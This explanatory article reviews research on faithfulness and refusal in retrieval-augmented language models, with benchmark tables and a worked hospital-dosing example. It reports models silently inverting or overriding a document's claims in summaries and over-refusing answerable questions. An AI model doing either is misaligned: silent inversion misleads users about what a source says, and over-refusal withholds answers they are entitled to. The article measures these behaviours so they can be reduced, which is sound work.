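In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents to test how much a model's own beliefs affect its reporting. The documents in each pair are identical except for one claim, which is presented as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The *confirming* version contains a claim the model accepts, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the *opposing* version contains its counterpart, that the Sun orbits the Earth. The documents average 264 words, and the main task is to summarize each in one sentence. A faithful summary reports the document's claim even if it is false.

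The researchers tested 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from eight families. The main measure is

FaithGap = faithfulness rate on confirming documents − faithfulness rate on opposing documents.

A summary is faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized 99.0% of confirming documents and 66.7% of opposing ones. This gap of 32.3 percentage points was the largest in the main test. The smallest gap was 3.8 points, for a version of Tulu-3 8B fine-tuned without safety examples.

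Within a family, larger models usually had larger gaps. The gap for Llama-3.1 grew from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion, and the gap for OLMo-3 after preference training grew from 11.3 at 7 billion to 24.7 at 32 billion. However, the comparison covers only two sizes per family, and for Tulu-3 after its first stage of fine-tuning, the gap shrank from 6.3 to 4.2 points in the larger model.

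The average gap was 30.7 points on safety-related topics, 16.8 on facts and mathematics, and about zero on contested questions, where a model has no settled belief. Nearly three quarters of the safety-related pairs concern stereotypes about social groups. Refusing to repeat a slur as a research finding is quite different from changing 20 mg to 40 mg, so the 16.8-point gap is more relevant to ordinary documents, though most of the items in that category are mathematics problems.

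A language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, labelled all the outputs. Its faithful-or-unfaithful labels matched the majority vote of five human annotators on all 100 outputs in a sample, but the sample is small and comes from one model's outputs.

### Silent inversion and open disagreement

The most misleading failure is what Zahraei and colleagues call *silent inversion*, in which the summary gives the opposite of the document's claim without indicating the change. One document stated that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, and GPT-4o's summary said the study had found consistent evidence refuting this. In the hospital example, silent inversion would be "The guideline sets a maximum of 40 mg", which misleads in the same way as the override with a citation.

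The FaithGap does not distinguish silent inversions from failures that a reader can see. The difference matters a lot for Claude, which refused to summarize 46.6% of the opposing documents on safety-related topics and silently inverted only 1.3%. Those refusals, about 180 in total, make up more than half of its roughly 313 failures on opposing documents. On false facts and mathematics, Claude openly added a correction in 23.4% of cases, which also counts as unfaithful. In that group, GPT-4o silently inverted 6.5% of documents, and Tulu-3 70B after preference training silently inverted 10.9%.

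The same Claude model almost never overrode Jeripity Venkata's false sentences, which contradicted little else that it had learned.

### Which part of training widens the gap

After learning from raw text, models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, which trains them on example answers. Many then go through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains them on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 are useful for studying these stages because their developers released checkpoints from each one.

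The gap grew sharply during DPO in all four models. It rose from 6.3 to 26.1 points in Tulu-3 8B and from 4.2 to 31.2 in Tulu-3 70B. In OLMo-3, it rose from 5.0 to 11.3 in the 7B version and from 12.3 to 24.7 in the 32B version. A final stage of reinforcement learning changed the gap by less than 4 points. DPO also made the failures harder to notice. In Tulu-3 70B, silent inversions on safety-related topics rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedged summaries rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

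Zahraei and colleagues call the effect "alignment-induced unfaithfulness", which suggests that safety training causes it. To test this, they trained one Llama-3.1 8B model on all of the Tulu-3 data and another on the same data without the examples that a classifier had marked as safety-related. The table gives the resulting gaps in percentage points.

| Training | Safety topics | Facts and mathematics | Contested questions | All |
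|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| Fine-tuning, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Without the safety data, the gap on safety topics after DPO was 7.5 points smaller, so those examples are one cause. But most of the gap remained, and DPO still added 11.5 points overall, compared with 12.1 with the full data. On facts and mathematics, the gap was larger without the safety data, so safety examples can't explain why these models correct false facts in a document. The comparison is imperfect because the filtered models also did worse on general ability tests. The study also doesn't report FaithGap for the model before any fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the first 9.7 points fine-tuning created.

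The preference data are a more likely cause. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that a faithful summary of an objectionable document often ends up as the rejected answer in a pair. They looked for signs of this in the Tulu-3 reward model, a separate model that scores answers according to such preferences. The faithful answer scored higher in 97.4% of comparisons on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics. When the document stated a false everyday fact, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, the faithful answer scored higher than one that corrected the document only 23.1% of the time. That result bears directly on factual overriding, although it comes from just 52 document pairs and the answers were written from templates.

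The researchers then reran only the DPO stage for Tulu-3 8B, using 1,119 pairs in which the faithful summary was preferred. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is the best evidence in the study that the choice of preferred answers matters, since DPO itself stayed the same. Nobody tested the retrained model's safety or general ability, so we don't know whether the change harmed either.

Zahraei and colleagues also found that, inside Gemma-3 27B, the vectors for the opposing and confirming versions of a document differed mainly along a single direction. One end was associated with words like "according", and the other with words like "despite" and "although". When they removed the component along this direction in 30 hand-picked safety cases, 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries became faithful and one faithful summary became unfaithful.

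### Reasoning, instructions and other tasks

Asking a model to reason step by step before summarizing widened the gap in 17 of the 22 checkpoints. The gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points for Llama-3.1 70B but shrank from 31.2 to 26.1 for Tulu-3 70B after DPO. Claude's gap barely changed, but only because its faithfulness fell sharply on both kinds of document, to 42.4% on confirming ones and 10.3% on opposing ones. Its reasoning often included arguments that the document was misinformation or a fabrication. Those arguments were reasonable, since the researchers had fabricated the documents, but the task was only to summarize them.

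Reasoning had the opposite effect on real text. The researchers gave seven models 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, and the average rate of unfaithful summaries fell from 40.9% to 30.5% when the models reasoned first. Silent inversions nearly disappeared, occurring in only two of 4,592 responses, and hedging was the main failure. The posts have no confirming versions for comparison, so some of the hedging may reflect how people summarize an informal post.

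Summarizing one document also differs from answering a question from several search results. In a test closer to RAG, the models had to say in one sentence what the study concluded, "based solely on what this document states". The average gap for the 19 open-weight checkpoints was 30.6 points on safety topics and 9.5 on facts and mathematics. The 9.5-point gap is probably the best estimate here for factual questions, but the test still used a single document and no search.

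For the summaries, Zahraei and colleagues also tried explicitly telling the models to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment. GPT-4o's faithfulness on opposing documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1% and DeepSeek-V3's from 83.2% to 97.0%, while Claude reached only 75.5%. Four of the 15 models tested this way got worse. One of them, Gemma-3 12B, had often reported an offensive claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, and Gemma's faithfulness on claims about social groups fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

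## Instructions to answer only from the text or refuse

A refusal instruction is the easiest defence against overriding to add, since it takes only a few sentences in the prompt. Models usually refuse as instructed when the text is clearly about something else, but much less reliably when it is on the right subject and lacks only the fact in question. The instruction also leads them to refuse some questions that the text does answer.

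### Wording the instruction

A weak version for the hospital example might read:

> Use the document below to answer the nurse's question. If you are not sure, say so.

A model can follow both sentences and still answer 40 mg. "Use the document" doesn't rule out other sources. "If you are not sure" refers to the model's confidence rather than the document's contents, and a model that assigns 40 mg a probability of 95% is sure. A model that does decline can use any wording, which makes it hard for software to tell a refusal from an answer.

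A stronger version would be:

> Answer only from the hospital guideline below. Do not use any other knowledge.
>
> The guideline answers the question only if it states a maximum daily dose for this drug and this kind of patient. A starting dose, a single dose or the maximum for a similar drug is not enough. You may convert units and do arithmetic with figures in the guideline.
>
> If the guideline does not answer the question, write NOT_IN_GUIDELINE and nothing else.

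The opening restricts the model to the supplied text. The middle paragraph defines when that text is insufficient, which prompt writers can easily leave out because they already know what a proper answer looks like. The prompt permits arithmetic because a page might give the limit as 5 mg four times a day, and a very literal model could refuse to convert that to 20 mg a day. The last line fixes the wording of a refusal, so a program can look for one string and, for example, refer the nurse to a pharmacist.

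Researchers' prompts vary in how much of this they include. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told a model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information", without defining what would be enough. To detect refusals, Fasolino's software searched for seven phrases, including "unclear" and "cannot determine". This list catches refusals that the model phrases in its own words, but it would also flag answers such as "The maximum is 20 mg, but the limit for children is unclear".

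The prompt in *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) is much more detailed. It allows common-sense inference and basic mathematics on the facts in the passages. It also lists seven refusal codes, most with a definition and an example, and ranks the six specific ones for cases where several apply. An operator could use such codes to choose the next step, such as searching again when information is missing or asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

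Neither study varied the parts of its prompt one at a time, so we don't know how much each part contributes. The source restriction clearly matters, since the closed models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment rarely followed the false sentence when the prompt told them to use their own knowledge. A required output format can weaken the instruction, for instance if it has a dose field that the model must fill.

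### Silent documents and contradicting ones

The instruction to refuse mainly helps when the document doesn't contain the answer. If a guideline gives a dose of 20 mg but the model learned 40 mg in training, that instruction doesn't apply, and only the instruction to answer from the text discourages the model from answering 40 mg.

A model may still refuse in the contradicting case, perhaps because 20 mg conflicts with its own knowledge. That would be an over-refusal, but it might be useful if it makes the nurse check.

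Fasolino's experiment gave a small model three passages, some of which a program had altered by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a "not". As the number of altered passages rose from none to three, the model lost more of the answers it had previously got right, up to about seven in ten. But it repeated a false name or number in less than a quarter of cases, and its refusals roughly doubled. Some of the edits produced nonsense, such as an Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany", so the model may have been reacting to garbled passages rather than to a clash with what it had learned.

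More than half of the answers that repeated an altered value also contained a statement after it that the context was insufficient. Software that searches for refusal phrases would count such an answer as a refusal, even though a nurse reading it would still see the false dose.

### Two error rates

An instruction to refuse can fail in two directions, and each needs its own rate:

missed-refusal rate = unanswerable questions that the model answered / all unanswerable questions

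over-refusal rate = answerable questions that the model refused / all answerable questions

A question is answerable here if the context contains the answer. The table shows four invented systems that each receive 1,000 questions. The search finds the answer for 900 of them.

| System | Missed-refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | Unsupported answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 30% | 5 | 270 |
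| Permissive | 20% | 3% | 20 | 27 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 900 |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |

Comparing the systems requires counting both missed refusals and over-refusals, because the system that refuses everything has the fewest missed refusals and the one that never refuses has the fewest over-refusals. Choosing between the cautious and the permissive system is harder, since the cautious one prevents 15 unsupported answers but adds 243 refusals, or about 16 for each answer prevented. A hospital might accept that ratio for questions about drug doses, unless staff get so many refusals that they stop using the system.

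The quality of the search also matters. If it found the answer for only 500 of the 1,000 questions, the cautious system would prevent 75 unsupported answers and produce 135 extra refusals, fewer than two for each unsupported answer prevented. Operators can shift this balance by rewording the prompt or by setting a minimum probability below which the system doesn't answer.

### Questions with deliberate flaws

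*RefusalBench* measures both rates on questions that were answerable until someone tampered with them. Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions that came with a single passage and 100 that came with ten passages, of which up to five were relevant. Leading models had answered all of these correctly. Language models then altered the question or the text, following one of 176 written recipes. The recipes belong to six categories:

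- **Ambiguity:** the question asks about "the company", and the passage mentions both the British and the Dutch East India Company.
- **Contradiction:** revenue is $10 million in one place and $12 million in another.
- **Missing information:** the question asks who the chief executive is, and the text doesn't name one.
- **False premise:** the question asks why a company's Mars division failed, but the company has no such division.
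- **Wrong level of detail:** the question asks for the average salary, and the text gives the salaries of two employees out of fifty.
- **No factual answer:** the question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the text gives only their dimensions.

Each category has three intensities. At low intensity, a careful reader can resolve the flaw, so the model should answer. At medium and high intensity, it should refuse. Four models wrote the altered items, and all four had to approve an item before it entered the benchmark, which has 1,600 single-passage items and 1,506 ten-passage items. A human expert checked 180 of each and accepted 93% of the single-passage items and 88% of the ten-passage items, so a fair number of items probably have the wrong label.

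The study covers more than 30 models. With ten passages, no model exceeded 50% "refusal accuracy", and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%. With a single passage, the best result was 73.0%, from Claude Sonnet 4. A refusal counted only if it also carried the right code, so a model that refused an ambiguous question but blamed missing information scored zero, even though it gave the user no wrong answer. A score below 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model answered more than half of the unanswerable questions. The two error rates ignore the codes and are more informative for most purposes. The table gives them in percent for the nine leading models.

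| Model | Missed, one passage | Over-refusal, one passage | Missed, ten passages | Over-refusal, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.6 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 41.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9 | 32.2 | 47.0 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11.0 | 33.0 | 35.4 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.1 | 36.7 | 29.7 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 62.8 | 6.0 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 25.5 | 47.1 | 28.7 |
| o4-mini | 21.5 | 17.8 | 47.9 | 32.9 |
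| Nova Pro | 13.6 | 29.3 | 10.0 | 79.6 |
| Nova Premier | 15.7 | 29.3 | 53.7 | 20.7 |

GPT-4o had by far the lowest missed-refusal rates, but with ten passages it hardly distinguished between unanswerable questions, of which it refused 94%, and answerable ones, of which it refused 89%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier separated the two groups better but still answered about half of the questions they should have refused.

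The measured over-refusal rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the "answerable" questions were the low-intensity ones, which also contain a flaw. A model that refuses one is being too strict about a real problem in the text. The tests date from June and July 2025, and all nine models are now well behind the best available.

The breakdown by category is more useful for the hospital guideline that doesn't contain the answer. When the altered text lacked the needed information, models still answered in 12% of cases on average with one passage and 57% with ten. Those answers could have come from training or from a strained reading of the remaining passages, and the score doesn't separate the two. When the text contradicted itself, the share of questions answered rose from 12% with one passage to 44% with ten. The results with ten passages are closer to normal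 use.

The evidence on whether larger models refuse more accurately is mixed, although Muhamed and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved refusal. Refusal accuracy stayed below 17% in Qwen 1.5 models of every size, but it rose from 5% to 19% between the smallest and largest OLMo-2 models and tripled between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Preference training, which widened the FaithGap in other models, raised refusal accuracy in OLMo-2, though by only 2.8 points on average.

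The reasoning result comes from Claude Sonnet 4 alone. With reasoning budgets of up to 4,096 tokens, its refusal accuracy stayed between 71.9% and 73.9%, and it answered slightly fewer of the answerable questions correctly. This is weak evidence about newer models that reason at much greater length.

Asking models for a confidence level along with the answer didn't help much. Most models chose the highest of five levels, 90% to 100% certainty, nearly all the time, and every model chose it in at least 73% of responses. When they chose that level, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 40.6%.

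### Passages about something else

Fasolino asked a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B compressed to 4 bits per parameter, about well-known people and places. In 147 runs, the model received three true passages on unrelated subjects, and it refused to answer every time.

When given no passages and told to use its own knowledge, the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. With untampered passages from an ordinary search, it answered 77.6% correctly and refused 12.2%. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages but "Not enough information" with them, because the search had missed the relevant text. Fasolino found eight such questions.

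Fasolino concludes that the model obeyed the instruction absolutely, and that the context replaced the model's own knowledge instead of competing with it. That fits the results for unrelated passages. The results probably differ from those in *RefusalBench* because missing information is much harder to notice when a passage is on topic. A reader can easily see that a passage about a bridge doesn't name a football team, but may miss that three pages of doses for the right drug never state the daily maximum. A search that ranks documents by similarity will tend to return on-topic pages like these.

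The experiment is also small. It covers one model and 37 different questions, some of them repeated, and the gap between 83.7% and 77.6% amounts to nine runs. The two conditions used different instructions. The questions were about famous subjects, so the results don't show how much retrieval helps with facts the model never learned, which is the usual reason for using it.

### When a refusal counts as a mistake

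Whether the Kaepernick refusal was a mistake depends on what the operator wants. The model followed its instructions, but a user who wanted the team's name did not get it.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, count such refusals as errors. They sort questions into four knowledge states, according to whether the model can answer from training and whether the context contains the answer:

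| | Context contains the answer | Context is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Answer | Answer from training, or refuse if the prompt allows only the context |
| Model does not know | Answer from the context | Refuse |

People disagree only about the top right cell. Zhou and colleagues want the model to answer there, and they define over-refusal as refusing a question the model could have answered from its own knowledge. A hospital that wants answers only from its guideline would consider the same refusal correct. The over-refusal rates from Zhou and colleagues are therefore not comparable with those in *RefusalBench*.

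The experiments still show how irrelevant text affects a model. Zhou and colleagues tested what a model knew by sampling 16 answers to each question and also taking its most likely answer. They then added ten passages that resembled the question but didn't answer it. Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the Chinese questions it knew when it had no passages, but refused 35.5% of them when given the ten irrelevant passages.

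When the model did answer, it was also right less often: 16.8% of the time with passages that didn't contain the answer, compared with 41.1% without passages. So in many cases it answered wrongly instead of refusing. When one of the ten passages contained the answer, it never refused and was right 86.3% of the time.

The Google study *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses a model to judge, from the question and the documents alone, whether the documents are sufficient to infer the answer. Another model labels each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination. Together, the two labels help an operator find the source of an error. A wrong answer from sufficient documents means the model misread or overrode the text. If the documents are insufficient, a model strictly instructed to answer only from the text should refuse. When it answers anyway, even correctly, at least part of the problem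 lies in the search.

One of the labelling prompts in the study's appendix swaps its definitions, using "sufficient" for documents that are not sufficient and "insufficient" for those that are. This may be only a misprint in the paper, but the same mistake in a working prompt could lead a model to answer when it should refuse, and vice versa.

### Refusing although the answer is there

The cleanest figures on over-refusal in the strict sense, where a model refuses even though the context contains the answer, come from *LIT-RAGBench* by Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026). They wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese about fictional companies, products and people, each with at least eight documents. They then removed the relevant documents to make another 54 questions that the model should refuse. Six more questions have contradictory or cut-off text. The prompt told models to answer from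 the context and to state that they could not answer if the evidence was missing. The researchers also translated the set into English.

Across the two languages, over-refusal rates ranged from 2.8% for GPT-4.1 mini to 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 refused 6.5% of the answerable questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.6% and Llama 3.1 8B 21.3%. These questions contain no deliberate flaw, which may be why most of the rates are far below those in *RefusalBench*.

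Claude Sonnet 4 also had the best score on the 60 questions that called for a refusal. It handled 57 correctly in Japanese and 58 in English, compared with 54 and 56 for GPT-5. But it also refused 8 of the 54 answerable questions in Japanese and 20 in English, while GPT-5 refused only 2 and 5. Over the two languages, Claude gave five fewer bad answers than GPT-5 but refused 21 more answerable questions.

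The benchmark has so few questions that each one changes the over-refusal rate in a given language by almost two percentage points. Claude's refusals rose from 8 to 20 when the same questions were translated, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on wording or language. Because the names are fictional, no model had a confident prior to fall back on. The benchmark therefore shows how often models invent an answer when the text doesn't provide one. Refusing may be harder when the model has a strong prior for a specific answer, such as 40 mg.

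Itai and colleagues also found a cause of over-refusal that operators can fix. When a long table was split into pieces that arrived in random order, nearly all models failed to find the right entry and often refused, even though each piece repeated the table's header. Dosing guidelines contain many long tables. Keeping the pieces together, or at least in order, might prevent more needless refusals than further changes to the prompt.

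### Training models to refuse

Developers can also train a model to refuse, but the model can then refuse questions it should answer. Zhou and colleagues tested R-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it answers wrongly, on Qwen2.5-7B. When given ten irrelevant passages, the tuned model refused 67.8% of the questions it had been able to answer without passages, up from 35.5% before tuning.

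Training worked better when the training prompts themselves contained irrelevant passages. The model learned to answer if it could do so from its own knowledge and to refuse otherwise. Refusals of questions it could answer this way fell to 27.0%, and the share of responses that were either correct answers or proper refusals rose from 29% to 62%.

But the same model did worse when the search succeeded. With one helpful passage among the ten, it refused 23% of the questions, while the untrained model refused none. Its refusal rate and the accuracy of its answers imply that it answered about 64% of all questions correctly, down from 86%. It had apparently learned to refuse whatever it didn't know from training, even when a passage contained the answer, which defeats the purpose of retrieval. Other versions, trained to always answer, had an over-refusal rate of zero with the ten irrelevant passages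 because they never refused.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tried to control this trade-off through the rewards in reinforcement learning. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and first fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples. In the second stage, the model earned rewards as follows, apart from a fixed point for correct formatting:

- On an answerable question, it got 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".
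- On an unanswerable question, it got 0.3 for "I don't know", plus 0.7 if it also explained correctly what was missing. Any other response got 0.

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering an answerable question correctly, and an 80% chance of correctly explaining why an unanswerable one has no answer. If p is the probability that the question is unanswerable, the average score is 0.6(1 − p) for answering and 0.86p − (1 − p) for refusing. Refusing scores higher only if p is above about 65%. Without the penalty for refusing answerable questions, that threshold would be about 41%.

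The model trained with the penalty refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions and 20.4% of answerable ones, while the model trained without it refused 82.4% and 36.2%. The original model refused 9.4% of unanswerable questions and 18.8% of answerable ones, so training with the penalty greatly reduced missed refusals and added few needless ones. It also raised the share of answerable questions answered correctly from 48.8% to 57.2%.

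Many of these questions are mathematics problems with a missing condition, and others have a false premise or an answer that nobody knows. They are not RAG questions. A model that notices an undefined variable may still fail to notice that a dose is missing from ten pages of a guideline, and Liang and colleagues did not test for this.

They also tested a method that operators could copy without training the model, which was to put five worked examples in the prompt, four answerable and one not. The 3-billion-parameter model then refused 59.2% of unanswerable questions, most of the way to the trained model's 68.1%, but its over-refusal rate rose to 23.2%. In a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 56.9% to 66.2%, and over-refusals from 11.5% to 15.0%. The 7-billion-parameter version refused no more often than before, although it became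 much better at explaining what was missing. A hospital could add an example in which the guideline covers a drug but gives no maximum dose. Since the effect evidently varies between models, it could then measure both error rates on its own documents.

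## JSON output with citation fields

A refusal instruction relies on the model to decide whether the guideline contains the dose. An operator can also require the model to cite a passage for each claim in a format that software can check, usually JSON. Software can then reject an answer if a quoted sentence isn't in any of the documents, but it can't easily check whether a real sentence supports the claim.

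### A schema for the dose question

A *schema* lists the fields that a JSON object must have and what each may contain. For the hospital, an answer could be a list of claims with four fields each:

| Field | Permitted content |
|---|---|
| `text` | One factual statement |
| `document_id` | The identifier of a document in the prompt, or null |
| `quote` | Words copied exactly from that document, or null |
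| `status` | "supported" or "not_in_documents" |

Null, JSON's empty value, serves here as an *escape value*, a permitted entry that lets the model leave a field unanswered. Without one, the model would have to fill the field, even with an invented answer.

Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum daily dose for adults and for children, and the guideline covers only adults. A good answer would be:

```json
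{
  "claims": [
    {
      "text": "Adults may take at most 20 mg a day.",
      "document_id": "dosing-guide",
      "quote": "The maximum daily dose is 20 mg.",
      "status": "supported"
    },
    {
      "text": "The guide gives no maximum for children.",
      "document_id": null,
      "quote": null,
      "status": "not_in_documents"
    }
  ]
}
```

The model fills in `status` itself, so a value of "supported" is unverified. The model could also write "The maximum for children is 10 mg", mark it "not_in_documents" and leave the quote empty, which would be an override in a valid format. To keep such text from reaching the nurse, the software can treat every "not_in_documents" entry as a refusal and show a fixed message instead.

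### Four mechanical checks

Software can run these checks in order, without another language model:

1. **Does the output parse?** The software tries to read the text as JSON and compares the fields with the schema. A missing bracket or field fails here.
2. **Does the document exist?** The identifier must belong to a document that the model received for this question. A document elsewhere in the hospital's collection doesn't count, because the model can't have read it.
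3. **Does the quote occur in the document?** The software searches the named document for the exact string. It should first even out spaces and line breaks, which often change when software extracts text from a PDF. Removing punctuation as well would be dangerous, since "2.0 mg" would then match "20 mg".
4. **Does every claim have a quote?** Each claim marked "supported" needs one. This has to be a separate check because most programming languages find an empty string in any text, so an empty quote would pass the search. A minimum length also helps, since "20 mg" alone may occur on every page.

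These checks catch invented documents, invented quotes and uncited claims. They would stop an override that quotes "The maximum daily dose is 40 mg" if the guideline contains no such sentence.

A model could write "Adults may take at most 40 mg a day", quote "The maximum daily dose is 20 mg" and still pass checks that the document exists, the quote is real and the claim has a quote. Requiring every number in the claim to appear in the quote would catch this error, but it would also reject a correct answer of 20 mg a day based on "5 mg four times a day".

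Even a number rule fails if the guideline covers several drugs. The sentence "The maximum daily dose is 40 mg" may be on page 9, under the heading for another drug. The claim and the quote would then agree, but the answer would be wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give a harmless example of a quote that lacks its subject's name. A sentence about "the reef" gives the year the Great Barrier Reef became a World Heritage Site, but not the reef's name. They would also cite the earlier clause that names it and leave out the rest of the sentence, which is about climate change and pollution. The dose schema could allow this by accepting a list of quotes for each claim, including the heading with the drug's name.

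Deciding in general whether a quote supports a claim takes a human reader or a verifier model.

### Constrained decoding

With *constrained decoding*, software blocks every token that would break the required format, so the model can't produce malformed JSON in the first place. It works as follows:

1. Before the model starts, software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define which texts are valid.
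2. During generation, a parser keeps track of the output's position within those rules. Its *state* might be "inside the `status` field, after the opening quotation mark". JSON objects can contain other objects, so the parser in *DConstrain* (2026) also keeps a stack, a list of the places it must return to when an inner object ends.
3. From the state, software computes a *mask* that marks each token in the vocabulary as permitted or forbidden. In a simplified grammar from *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), only a quotation mark or a closing brace may follow an opening brace.
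4. Software sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. Softmax turns that into a probability of zero, and the permitted tokens share the full 100%.
5. The model picks a token, the parser moves to its next state, and the cycle repeats.

This need not slow the model down much. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, software can compute the masks for a simple grammar in advance and look one up at each step.

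The method does improve the output's format. On 100 JSON tasks, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared a grammar built from each task's schema, a general JSON grammar and no constraint. For every model tested, the schema-based grammar gave the best results and unconstrained generation the worst.

The parse check is still worth keeping because commercial versions have gaps. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* feature compiles a schema into a grammar, but the output can still break the schema if the model refuses on safety grounds or reaches its length limit. The model may also change the capitalization of a permitted value. The feature doesn't support minimum text lengths, so an empty quote is valid unless the operator adds a pattern that requires at least one character.

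A schema can list the permitted values of a field. An operator could limit the citation field to the identifiers of the retrieved documents, so the model could not name any others. Generic identifiers such as "doc1" to "doc5" would let the operator reuse the same schema for every question, so the system would not have to compile a new grammar each time.

### Restricting quotes to the source

The schema requires text in the `quote` field but can't require that the text come from the guideline. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) explains that a grammar fixed in advance can't force the output to reproduce the input, because a context-free grammar can't express the copying of arbitrary text.

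The software therefore has to build the mask from the documents in the prompt. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) did this for a model called GopherCite. The model can use any token while it writes its claim. A special marker then starts the quote, and the system allows only tokens that continue a string found in the documents until another marker ends the quote.

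Suppose the model has written "The maximum daily dose is" inside a quote, and gives "40" a probability of 70% and "20" a probability of 25%. If the documents continue that phrase only with "20", the mask removes every other token, including "40", and the probability of "20" rises to 100%. The quote is now accurate, but the mask did not apply to the claim, which the model wrote earlier and which may still give 40 mg.

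The mask also works on one token at a time. If the documents contain the sentence about the other drug, the mask still permits "40". A model that begins a quote with "The maximum" might also end up quoting a sentence about the maximum single dose, because it can't revise tokens it has already generated. Placing `document_id` before `quote` lets the software restrict the quote to that document, which helps with the first problem unless the document covers both drugs.

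### Finding the document but not the passage

In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested how well models cite both a document and a quote. Their framework, FullCite, requires the model to give a document identifier and a verbatim passage after each claim. They compared three methods on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

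With *prompting*, the model only received instructions to cite in this format. With *constrained decoding*, a state machine enforced the format and the exact wording of the passage. If the output failed, the model retried up to three times, with more randomness each time. With *alignment*, the model wrote freely, and software then replaced any inexact quote with the most similar passage in the cited document. Similarity was the number of words the two texts shared divided by the number of distinct words in both combined, with a threshold of 0.7.

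The questions came from three datasets: ASQA (ambiguous questions answered from Wikipedia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ExpertQA (32 fields). Annotations showed which documents and passages contained the evidence. For ASQA and ExpertQA, a GPT model marked the passages and the researchers reviewed them. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the model's citations that were correct with the share of the correct evidence that it cited.

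| Model and dataset | Document: prompted | Document: constrained | Document: aligned | Passage: prompted | Passage: constrained | Passage: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ASQA | 33.87 | 74.59 | 80.98 | 12.80 | 55.11 | 61.87 |
| Qwen3-8B, BioASQ | 58.08 | 43.37 | 49.25 | 6.18 | 17.35 | 24.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, ExpertQA | 56.42 | 65.80 | 53.92 | 5.56 | 27.23 | 28.44 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ASQA | 18.16 | 39.43 | 53.17 | 12.42 | 29.99 | 41.80 |
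| Gemma-3-12B, BioASQ | 36.57 | 38.91 | 43.37 | 28.84 | 20.76 | 20.90 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ExpertQA | 42.15 | 56.06 | 44.18 | 16.01 | 27.34 | 30.13 |

The document score is higher than the passage score in all 18 comparisons, often by a factor of two or more. Choosing a document is easier because the prompts held only 1.6 to 5 documents on average. But the gap matters because much of the research on citations deals only with citing whole documents. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers, of which 43% cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs and only 12% cite sentences.

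Alignment gave the best passage score in five of the six rows. The exception is Gemma on BioASQ, where prompting scored 28.84 and alignment 20.90. For Qwen on BioASQ, alignment improved the passage score but lowered the document score from 58.08 to 49.25.

The jump from 12.80 to 61.87 on ASQA probably overstates the effect of alignment. Alignment changes only the quote, so it can't explain why the document score also rose, from 33.87 to 80.98. The aligned version also retried answers with invalid citations and, after three failed retries, replaced them with "Cannot answer using provided documents." On ASQA this happened for 41.7% of questions with alignment and 56.6% with constrained decoding, compared with 0.2% refusals with prompting. If the scores exclude those questions, part of the gain comes from dropping the hard ones. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that many ASQA documents didn't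 explicitly state the answer, in which case some of these refusals were appropriate.

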